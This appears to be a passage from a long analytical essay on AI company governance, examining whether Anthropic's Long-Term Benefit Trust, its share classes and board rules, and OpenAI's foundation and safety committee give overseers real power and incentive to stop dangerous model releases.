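The difference comes from limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose the value of their shares but don't have to pay the company's debts. Outsiders would suffer the other $19 trillion of damage and couldn't recover it from the shareholders. Shareholders would gain from the release unless the chance of disaster reached 0.5%, but society would start to lose at 0.025%. Between those two figures, a board that serves only the shareholders will sell a model that society would be better off without.

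Lenders face a milder version of this problem. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling showed that the owners of an indebted company have a reason to take big risks, because they keep the gains and share the losses with their lenders. Lenders expect this, so they charge more interest or write conditions into the loan. The public can't do either, because it has no contract with an AI company.

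A trustee without equity gets none of the $5 billion and has no shares to lose. If disaster struck, the trustee, as one of about eight billion people, would bear about $2,500 of the $20 trillion on average, or an expected loss of $2.50 given the 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The trustee is therefore almost indifferent financially, because having no shares removes a reason to release the model without adding a reason to hold it back.

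Having no equity also makes a trustee's vote harder to interpret. A founder's vote to hold back a model is some evidence of concern about safety, because the founder gives up money by casting it. A trustee, who gives up no money, might vote the same way out of concern, excessive caution or little interest in the decision.

### What moves a trustee instead of money

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep the trustees' own finances out of their decisions. When it announced a new trustee in July 2026, Anthropic explained that trustees hold no equity, don't share in the profits and receive pay only for their time and service. They influence releases mainly through the directors they elect, so their non-financial motives matter most when they choose and advise those directors.

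Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees have a legal duty to strike the same balance between profit and mission as the company's directors. The duty doesn't specify how much weight to give each, so a trustee could probably defend every decision even if they nearly always favoured investors or nearly always favoured caution.

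The Trust has a purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so no member of the public can claim to be one. The trust agreement authorises the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough to enforce it. The people with a clear right to take trustees to court are therefore mostly people who would lose money if the trustees were too cautious. A stockholder worried about AI could sue because the trustees weren't cautious enough, but would have to meet the same shareholding requirements.

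Conviction is probably a stronger motive than the law. Anthropic says its board spent a year looking for the first trustees and wanted people with a deep understanding of AI's risks. But no contract can guarantee that trustees will keep their convictions or that their successors will share them. Conviction may also lead a trustee to support a risky release, if they accept Anthropic's argument that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead.

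Concern for their reputations can also push trustees toward either releasing a model or holding it back. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued that outside directors monitor managers partly to be known as good monitors. A famous trustee would hate to have approved a model that caused a disaster. But if the trustees hold back a model and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether they prevented a disaster or wasted several billion dollars. Other overseers will remember how heavily the public criticized the directors who dismissed Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023.

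Trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers will re-evaluate them often, according to Morley and colleagues. The serving trustees choose new ones but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Short terms make it easier to replace a trustee who does no work, but also one who causes trouble. A trustee who enjoys the position has a reason to stay on good terms with the other trustees, who have to work with the company.

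A trustee might also hope for a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of this job influenced his work as a trustee, and his knowledge of the Trust may be useful inside the company. But senior jobs at AI companies usually come with shares. If trustees can expect to move into such jobs, the ban on equity only postpones their financial interest.

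### Information and effort

Even well-intentioned trustees need to know which models are dangerous, and they learn this mainly from the company. According to Morley and colleagues, trustees can ask for any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. Those exceptions are sensible, but trustees can't ask for the results of a test if they don't know it was run.

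In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss distinguishes two reasons a company might release something unsafe. Its leaders may have a conflict of interest, or they may fail to recognise the danger. Outsiders without equity have less of a conflict, but they know less than the founders and may be worse at judging technical risks. Replacing founders with trustees could therefore reduce conflicts of interest but make the company's leaders more likely to miss a danger.

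To see how much this matters, suppose a company builds ten models. One is the dangerous model from the start of this section, which would leave society $15 billion worse off on average. The other nine each carry only a 0.01% chance of the same disaster, so each would leave society $3 billion better off.

| Who decides | What they do | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Release all ten | $12.0 billion gain |
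| Trustees who judge 60% of models correctly | Release most safe models, and the dangerous one 40% of the time | $10.2 billion gain |
| Trustees who judge 80% of models correctly | Release more safe models, and the dangerous one 20% of the time | $18.6 billion gain |

The trustees do better than the shareholders only if they judge at least 64% of models correctly. The required accuracy would be lower if more of the models were dangerous. Trustees therefore need good information as well as freedom from a financial stake, at least while most models are safe to release.

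Judging a model's risks well also takes work. Anthropic's risk report in August was 186 pages long, and a trustee who wanted to check it properly would have to question the staff who wrote it. Suppose this took 100 hours and reduced the chance of the $20 trillion disaster by one in a million. The work would be worth $20 million to society, but the trustee's own share, as one of eight billion people, would be a quarter of a cent.

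Small shareholders, like trustees without equity, have little financial reason to read the report, and most won't. A founder with $18 billion in shares would gain about $18,000 in expectation from a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of a disaster that would wipe those shares out. Equity therefore gives large owners a reason to study a danger, but also a reason to accept too much of it. Trustees have no equity, so their reason to study it has to come from conscience, professional pride or hourly pay.

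*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a director elected by the Trust resigned in May and that the trustees still hadn't filled the seat by 7 October. The delay may be a sign of low effort, or the trustees may simply have been careful, since few people are both qualified to help oversee a company like Anthropic and free of conflicts of interest. But it left the company without one of its seven directors during the months when it released Fable 5, withdrew it and prepared to sell shares to the public.

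### The trustees

The Trust has five seats. On 21 October 2026 it had four members, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank on defence and foreign policy
- Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and won a Nobel prize in economics
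- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating and who advises the US government on defence and technology.

The fifth seat had been Cuéllar's.

Anthropic's trustees all had successful careers before the company asked for their help, and they have a lot of reputation to lose, so they are probably harder to pressure. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, which gave him experience with rare disasters that ordinary companies have little reason to prevent.

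None of the four made a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, did, and he founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Of the original five, only Shah remains. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If so, the trustees may be better at noticing when executives ignore their own rules than at noticing when the rules are wrong.

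The ban on equity doesn't rule out every financial interest in Anthropic's success. Shah and Fontaine run nonprofits, which need donations, and Anthropic's founders, staff and benefit fund will have very large sums to give away, and more if the company's shares rise. There is no sign that this has influenced either trustee.

### Founders, staff and investors

Shareholders don't all want the same thing either. The next table applies the original example, with its $5 billion gain and 0.1% chance of disaster, to people and organisations with different stakes. It leaves out each person's expected loss of $2.50 as a member of the public.

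| Decision-maker | Expected share of the profit | Expected loss from a disaster | Net result of a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small investor with $1 million in shares | $5,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 gain |
| Engineer with $5 million in shares | $25,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 gain |
| Founder with 1.8% of the company | $90 million | $18 million | $72 million gain |
| The same founder after giving away 80% | $18 million | $3.6 million | $14.4 million gain |
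| Charitable foundation with 26% of the company | $1.3 billion | $260 million | $1.04 billion gain |
| Index fund with 5% of every large listed company | $250 million | $450 million | $200 million loss |
| Trustee without equity | None | None | None |

The founder's 1.8% is roughly the stake each of Anthropic's co-founders owned early in 2026, when it was worth about $7 billion, according to figures cited in Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). At the $1.5 trillion valuation of November, 1.8% would be worth $27 billion, although new shares issued since early 2026 will have reduced the percentage. Ordinary pay matters much less, with Dario Amodei receiving nearly $18 million in 2025, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026).

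Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge weakens greed as a motive because it greatly reduces what a founder can personally spend, and someone with billions left over may not care much about another $14 million anyway. But it doesn't reduce the value of the shares. A founder who wants to use the money to cure diseases has as much reason as before to want the price to rise, can feel better about wanting that, and may be more inclined to think that a profitable release will do good.

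An engineer's position is different because shares may be most of what the engineer owns. If the company collapsed, a diversified investor would lose a small part of a portfolio, while the engineer would lose both savings and a job. This gives staff a reason to be more cautious than investors about risks to the company, but not about harm that falls only on outsiders. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls employees with equity "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about the social mission. But Anthropic's employees have asked the company to match billions of dollars in donations, so some of them may care less about profit than the note predicts.

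The index fund is the only investor in the table that would vote against the release. Such a fund holds a small piece of every large listed company, so it loses money when one company damages the others. In the table, $8 trillion of the $20 trillion in damage is assumed to fall on other listed companies. The fund's share of those losses is much bigger than its share of the profit.

Index funds would lose money in a disaster, which gives them a financial reason to protect the public that trustees lack, but their managers would bear almost none of that loss. The managers mostly earn fees on the money they look after, and studying one company's AI models is expensive. A fund's losses also don't include harm to people without savings, or to anything else that isn't a listed company. And at Anthropic, public investors' votes generally can't change an outcome.

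Some investors profit in ways that don't depend on their shares. Weiss points out that large technology companies often invest in AI start-ups to get early access to technology or to find customers for their own services. Amazon and Google, for instance, sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Such an investor might favour a release even if it expected no gain on its shares.

This is one reason Weiss doubts that capping investors' profits, as OpenAI did until October 2025, makes a company safer. Another is that a cap makes investors more averse to financial risk. They may then oppose stricter safety standards that cost money now and pay off only later, since they won't share in a large payoff. In the example, though, an investor who had already reached the cap would oppose the release, because they would get none of the $5 billion and a disaster would still destroy their shares.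 A cap could make investors dislike both dangerous releases and expensive precautions, and it's hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

OpenAI's overseers have a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack, though it belongs to their nonprofit and not to them personally. That nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26% of the company and had the right to more shares if OpenAI's value rose far enough. Microsoft owned 27%, and other investors and current and former employees owned the remaining 47%. The Foundation's endowment consists largely of shares in the company it is supposed to restrain.

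A foundation with 26% of the company in the example would expect the release to add $1.04 billion to its funds for good causes. Its directors couldn't keep that money, but they would decide where it went. Fried and Reiter think this gives them a reason to favour profit, since less money would mean less power for them. A director might in good faith compare the hospitals that $1.04 billion could build with a disaster that will almost certainly not happen. That comparison is easy to make because the money and the hospitals are concrete, but it leaves out most of society's expected loss.

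On safety and security, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the company's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on this duty. It is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's trustees and directors, who balance shareholders' interests against other aims.

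OpenAI combines a strict duty with a large financial interest, while Anthropic combines a loose duty with no financial interest. Anthropic has a charitable fund that owns shares in the company, but Kahn reported that the fund is separate from the Trust. The trustees who elect directors don't give away the fund's money, so a higher share price doesn't give them more power.

A rule about what directors may consider is difficult to enforce, because nobody can observe what they are thinking. Removing their financial interest doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. But OpenAI's charter is more helpful to a director who has already decided to be careful, because shareholders can't easily complain that the decision was too expensive.

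### Companies that foundations own

Boards without a personal stake have long run large companies, especially in Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The economist Steen Thomsen has spent decades comparing such companies with ordinary ones.

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), by Thomsen and Caspar Rose, found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than the others. Theory suggests they should have done badly, because the people on a foundation's board can't keep the profits, nobody can buy the company and replace them, and the foundation has no owners of its own. In later work, Thomsen and other colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer.

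These results suggest that people don't need shares to take an interest in a company. At least in Denmark, duty, reputation and professional pride seem to be enough to motivate a board. The results also suggest that boards without equity tend to be patient and financially cautious, which is roughly what Anthropic would want from its trustees. But foundations may have kept control mainly of companies that were already doing well, so the comparison could make foundation control look better than it is.

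In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen compared the foundations with one another. Companies did better when the foundation's board was more distant from the company's management, for example because different people sat on the two boards. A more distant board seems to judge managers more objectively. Anthropic follows that pattern, since its trustees elect other people as directors. In the OpenAI arrangement that Fried and Reiter describe, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

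American evidence is less favourable to trustee control. A charitable trust that supports a school controls the chocolate maker Hershey. In 2002 its trustees said they might sell the company, and Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later calculated that the share price rose by more than 25% beyond what the market would explain. Pennsylvania's attorney general opposed the sale, the trustees gave it up, and the price fell again. Klick and Sitkoff took this as a sign that trustee control had been costing the company a lot of money. Part of the increase was probably the premium buyers pay for almost any company, so the cost may have been smaller than the rise suggests.

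None of this evidence tests whether people without equity will give up profit to protect outsiders, which is the question that matters most for AI. Fried and Reiter point out that Hershey's trustees need dividends from the company to run the school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation needs dividends to pay for medical research. Both want their company to make as much money as possible over the long run. Thomsen's companies show that a board without a personal stake can look after a business, but not that it will restrain the business to protect outsiders.

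### The Ben & Jerry's argument

Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, could find only three companies that sold shares to profit-seeking investors and then let people those investors hadn't chosen give up profit for a conflicting mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They call these people guardians. Critics usually say guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and staff all press for profit. Fried and Reiter agree this can happen but think guardians may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission.

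When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private. Then in July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's wouldn't renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

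Customers and several US states retaliated against Unilever. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reported that the states' pension funds sold almost $1 billion of its securities and that its market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors' attempt to end those sales made them more secure. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business.

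The boycott can't explain all of Unilever's losses, because investors sold its shares heavily in January 2022 when they heard of its unpopular £50 billion bid for a consumer-health business. But the dispute was clearly expensive, and the directors didn't get what they wanted.

The second example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Some of the researchers most concerned about safety later founded competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that the board nearly wiped out the investors' stakes and may have made OpenAI less safe.

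Fried and Reiter trace both failures to the guardians' incentives. A company can pay its managers in shares because everyone can see the share price. There is no similar measure of how much good a decision did for humanity, so a company can't reward guardians for good decisions. Investors can't dismiss guardians for bad ones unless the company has given investors that power. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals", meaning that they act on behalf of others but answer to nobody.

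If trustees arranged for a board to cancel the release of an AI model that the staff thought was safe, the best engineers might leave for a less careful company and build a similar model there. The investors would then lose money, the model would reach the public anyway, and the careful company would have less influence over what happened next. Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one or two companies can do little for the public if rivals without guardians take over whatever those companies give up.

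Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic less exposed than OpenAI, mainly because a large enough majority of stockholders can end the Trust. Fear of that should stop the trustees from going too far, though Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it could also stop them from going far enough. Fried told Gioino that even a well-behaved Trust has a drawback, since executives need agreement from more people and this can "throw sand in the gears". Someone worried about hasty releases may want a little of that delay.

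### The case for guardians

Defenders of these structures start from the $15 billion loss in the first example. Anthropic argued in 2023, well before Fried and Reiter's paper, that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company but the general public can't. The usual arrangement, a board that answers to shareholders, therefore works less well as the possible harm to outsiders grows. Such a board has a known bias towards releasing dangerous models. Guardians may also make mistakes, but they have no financial reason to err consistently in one direction.

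Anthropic also expected the Trust to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone. It had extreme events in mind, such as a model that might cause a catastrophe, and wanted leaders who would check for that before trying to be first to market. The Ben & Jerry's directors got into trouble over a much more ordinary decision, where to sell ice cream. But nobody in 2000 expected them to do that, and a trustee in 2040 may also interpret "extreme" in a way nobody expects today.

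Two failures are not much evidence, and the second is disputed. Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that people still disagree about why the OpenAI board acted, and that an independent review pointed to a breakdown in trust. If the directors fired Altman because they thought he had misled them, an ordinary board might have done the same. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors' motives are uncertain and that guardians may work well for decades. They say they don't know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society, and they accept that guardians who harm investors but advance the mission may be working as intended.

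Investors who buy the shares today at least know what they are getting. Neela Hummel, a financial planner quoted in *Neela Hummel on Anthropic* (How Is Incorruptible Going?, 2026), welcomed Anthropic's separation of "economics and stewardship", which usually go together. Public investors bought the shares in November despite the risk that Fried and Reiter describe.

Societies also trust people without a financial stake to make other important decisions. Judges can't own shares in the companies whose cases they hear, and central bankers earn no commission on the results of the interest rates they set. Neither group can be paid according to how much good it does, but both mostly do their jobs well. However, judges publish their reasons and can be corrected by higher courts, and central bankers have to explain themselves to elected politicians. Outsiders can't follow the work of Anthropic's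 trustees in the same way. According to loops, even the agreement that set out the trustees' powers still wasn't public on 7 October 2026.

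## Whether trustees can stop a release

Anthropic published its trust agreement on 26 October 2026 as one of the 33 exhibits described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The trustees have no general power to forbid a launch. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration statement explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. Trustees who object to a release must either persuade the executives who decide or change the board above those executives. The one exception comes from a company policy and applies only to some releases.

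### From an objection to a cancelled launch

To stop a release, trustees first have to know it is coming. Morley and colleagues explain that the Trust's special share entitles it to advance notice of certain important board actions. loops gives two examples from the company charter in force before the public offering: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. An ordinary launch might not count as transferring a model, because customers never receive the model itself.

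Anthropic describes the trustees' role as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. Executives don't have to follow the advice.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Anthropic decides whether to release a model. Before each release, a team tests whether the model could help cyberattackers. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then have the final say on whether the risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate. A safety and risk committee of the board helps with oversight. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The Trust elected both of them, so trustees with concerns would know whom to contact. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker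 that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on a release.

The exception is when Anthropic's case for a release relies heavily on the argument that the model adds relatively little risk because other developers' systems already create so much. Both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the risk report, so the trustees could block the release, at least on that justification, by withholding approval.

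This rule is the closest the trustees come to a direct veto, but executives who base their case on good safeguards don't need the Trust's approval. Executives are also probably the first to judge whether a report relies "heavily" on the other argument. The rule is part of a company policy, which is easier to change than the charter. The October 2024 version let the board amend the policy after consulting the Trust, without needing its consent.

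In all other cases the trustees have to work through the board. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, puts a company's management under the direction of its board. A majority of directors could therefore order the chief executive to cancel a launch, and could fire a chief executive who refused. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, enough to win a vote if all four agree.

They may not agree. Directors owe their duties to the company and don't take orders from the trustees who elected them. Suppose the three other directors want to release a model and the trustees want to stop it:

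| Board | Votes to stop | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four Trust-elected directors object | 4 | 3 | No release |
| One of the four favours the release | 3 | 4 | Release |
| The trustees remove that director | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| The trustees also elect a replacement who objects | 4 | 3 | No release |

Removing a director is therefore not enough. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks a tie, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, Dario Amodei would have the deciding vote when the board is tied on whether to overrule his own decision.

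The trustees may also be too slow. The board seat that fell vacant in May was still empty in late October, a much longer time than the nine-week hold on Mythos Preview. The board could postpone a launch to give the trustees time, but it would have no reason to if it wanted to proceed.

Sharma suggests that investors also ask whether the company could afford to stop. He would have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before the board approves any launch, including its effect on computing bills, promises to customers and staff pay. Anthropic now has plenty of cash for such a delay. Vonk put the net proceeds of its offering at about $78.8 billion, plus $26.0 billion from a concurrent private share sale. Executives would probably worry more about missing a revenue forecast than about running out of cash.

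### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's registration statement divides its stock into five classes, and Vonk also found five in the documents after the offering. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how long the special votes last.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists | Gains power if Class F ends |
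| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Becomes Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Trust, with one share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No expiry date |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, with one share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other three directors | Ends if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days |
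| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | Holders lose it if they join a rival |

Popular AI points out that the founders' 50.1% vote and the Trust's vote for four directors cover different questions, so the founders can't simply outvote the trustees when those directors are elected. Selling more shares to the public doesn't dilute the founders' vote, and Lichtenberg reported that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in that vote.

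The founders vote as a group. If a majority of them can't agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. This is the main case where public investors could decide an outcome, but insiders would still control some of the Class A votes. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and Rijo found that two charities had given Amodei irrevocable authority to vote their stock.

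### How others can overrule the trustees

One of the Trust's four directors is a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the trustees need approval from the board's nominating committee to elect this director, or to remove the director without alleging misconduct. If the committee refuses, the company's employees decide by vote.

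This rule matters because the trustees need all four Trust-elected seats for a majority and control only three of them outright. Suppose the designated director favours a release and the other three Trust-elected directors oppose it. The trustees try to replace the designated director, the committee refuses, and the employees support the committee. The director stays, and the release goes ahead by four votes to three.

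The committee isn't independent of management. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls most of the board. KSL reports that the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee, which acts as a check on the Trust.

Employees could still side with the trustees. Some already fear that executives will put profit first, and people who have tested a dangerous model may be the hardest to convince that it is safe. But employees own shares, and many work for the executives whose plan the trustees are resisting. Those who leave for a rival in protest lose their vote. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and the contest over the designated director is at least one way they could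 do it.

Shareholders can also end the Trust altogether if a large enough majority agrees, a power that Fortune (2026) called a "kill switch". The charter in force before the offering didn't contain this power. According to loops, converting the Trust's special share into ordinary stock required the Trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several classes of stock, so loops presumed that the power was in the trust agreement, which was still private at the time.

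Some accounts put the required majority at 85%. That figure needs checking against the filed agreement, because it doesn't appear in Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust or on the cover pages of its registration statement. Anthropic also said in 2023 that the threshold would rise as the Trust gained power, so an early figure could be out of date.

If the 85% figure is right, much depends on whether the founders' special share counts in the vote. If it counts for its full 50.1%, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of everyone else's votes, to end the Trust. Public investors could never end it against the founders' wishes. If the special share doesn't count, holders of just over 15% of the ordinary votes could save the Trust. With 12 billion voting shares, for example, the founders' own stock would come to 14%, so they would need only a few allies to save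 it.

Under either assumption, the founders have a lot of influence over whether the Trust survives. Trustees would risk little by opposing a release that the founders also opposed. They would risk more by trying to stop one that the founders, the staff and most investors all wanted, which is when an independent check would be most useful.

### What the trustees have done

Most of the trustees' known decisions are appointments. They elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. loops inferred that they also chose Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. They have also filled vacancies among themselves, most recently with Christopher Stubbs in October.

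The Trust gained its majority gradually. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it would first elect one of five directors and eventually three. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston dates the majority to 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment and said that Trust-appointed directors now outnumbered the others.

Trust-elected directors outnumbered the others on Anthropic's board for less than seven weeks. Their majority ended in May, when one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned, leaving three Trust-elected directors and three others. The Trust had no working majority on 7 April, when Anthropic announced the restriction of Mythos Preview, or on 9 June, when Fable 5 went on sale. It still formally controlled a majority of the seats and could have restored its advantage by filling the vacant one.

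The best-known case of the trustees influencing a release is Mythos, whose limited rollout they encouraged, according to the Financial Times. This suggests that they knew about the model before the public did and had an opinion on it, so their role isn't purely ceremonial. But Anthropic's executives also wanted a limited rollout, and the result would probably have been the same without the trustees' advice, so the case doesn't show how much power they have.

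A better test would be a launch that executives wanted and trustees opposed. No such dispute is publicly known, nor is any case in which the trustees removed a director or refused to approve a risk report. They may have changed executives' minds in private, or a chief executive who expected an objection may have dropped a plan before a vote. Outsiders can't distinguish either possibility from trustees always going along with management.

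### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Directors of another AI company did use their power against its chief executive. In November 2023, a nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI. Three of the directors worked for the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders without equity: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET.

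On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

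Investors had no vote on Altman's dismissal. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only just before the public did. It could still put pressure on the board, and by Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman and was ready to hire their colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

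The employees had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt, and a collapse of the company could have made the shares almost worthless. Money needn't have been the main reason for the revolt, since many employees liked Altman and the board had barely explained its decision.

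Altman and the board reached a deal late on 21 November, four days after the dismissal. He returned as chief executive, though without his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

According to Stokel-Walker, the independent review blamed Altman's removal on a breakdown in trust, not on concerns about AI safety, and the dispute wasn't about whether to release a particular model. The review also found that the board had the authority to remove Altman, but that his conduct hadn't required it to. Candour still affects safety, because a board can't stop a release it doesn't know about. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

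Those directors had more direct power than Anthropic's trustees because they could dismiss the chief executive themselves. They lost because the staff threatened to leave and had somewhere else to go, and the company could hardly function without them. Nobody outvoted the directors or took them to court. Anthropic's employees could also threaten to leave, whatever the trust agreement allows the trustees to do.

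A dispute over a dangerous model might go differently from the one in 2023, when the directors asked employees to accept the loss of a popular leader without much explanation. Directors who wanted to delay a launch could publish test results, keep the chief executive and promise to reconsider in a month. Staff would then have less reason to revolt, and those who shared the concern might support the delay. The directors would be in a weaker position if the evidence were too sensitive to show to most of the company.

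### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, now has direct power to stop a release, which Anthropic's trustees mostly lack. In October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general that confirmed the committee's authority to require safety measures, including halting a release. Stokel-Walker notes that the committee can do this even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

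Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group normally assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether those safeguards are sufficient. The committee can then overrule a decision to release without first replacing a director or winning an employee vote.

The committee is not known to have halted a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. Reports describe the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's decision. The committee may have been involved, but OpenAI had good business reasons to cancel the model anyway.

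The overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's could make a halt less likely. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. Kolter serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote, so he can hear the commercial arguments for a release without being responsible for the company's profits.

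| | Anthropic's trustees | OpenAI's safety committee |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power to stop a release | Only by refusing approval when the company relies heavily on the risk from rivals | Yes |
| Indirect power | Election of four of seven directors | The wider Foundation appoints and removes all the company's directors |
| Source of the direct power | Company policy | Agreement with a state attorney general |
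| Known use against executives' wishes | None | None |

Where the power to stop a release comes from may matter as much as how far it extends. Anthropic's board can probably rewrite the company's policy on its own, while OpenAI would have to go back to the attorney general. One critic quoted by Fortune expects OpenAI to do that if its structure ever keeps it from going public at a good price.

### What the law lets directors do

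Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. The statute doesn't say how much weight their directors must give to shareholders, to people the company affects and to its public purpose. (On safety and security, OpenAI's charter adds its stricter duty to consider only the mission.)

Suppose Anthropic's board holds back a model and the company loses $500 million in profit. A shareholder sues, arguing that the danger was exaggerated. The directors are protected if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved. A few bad test results and a record of the discussion would probably be enough.

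The same protection covers a board that releases a risky model. The law allows directors to hold back a model at the company's expense, but rarely requires them to. If they read the risk report, considered the public and decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, a court is unlikely to overrule them. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports experts' view that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

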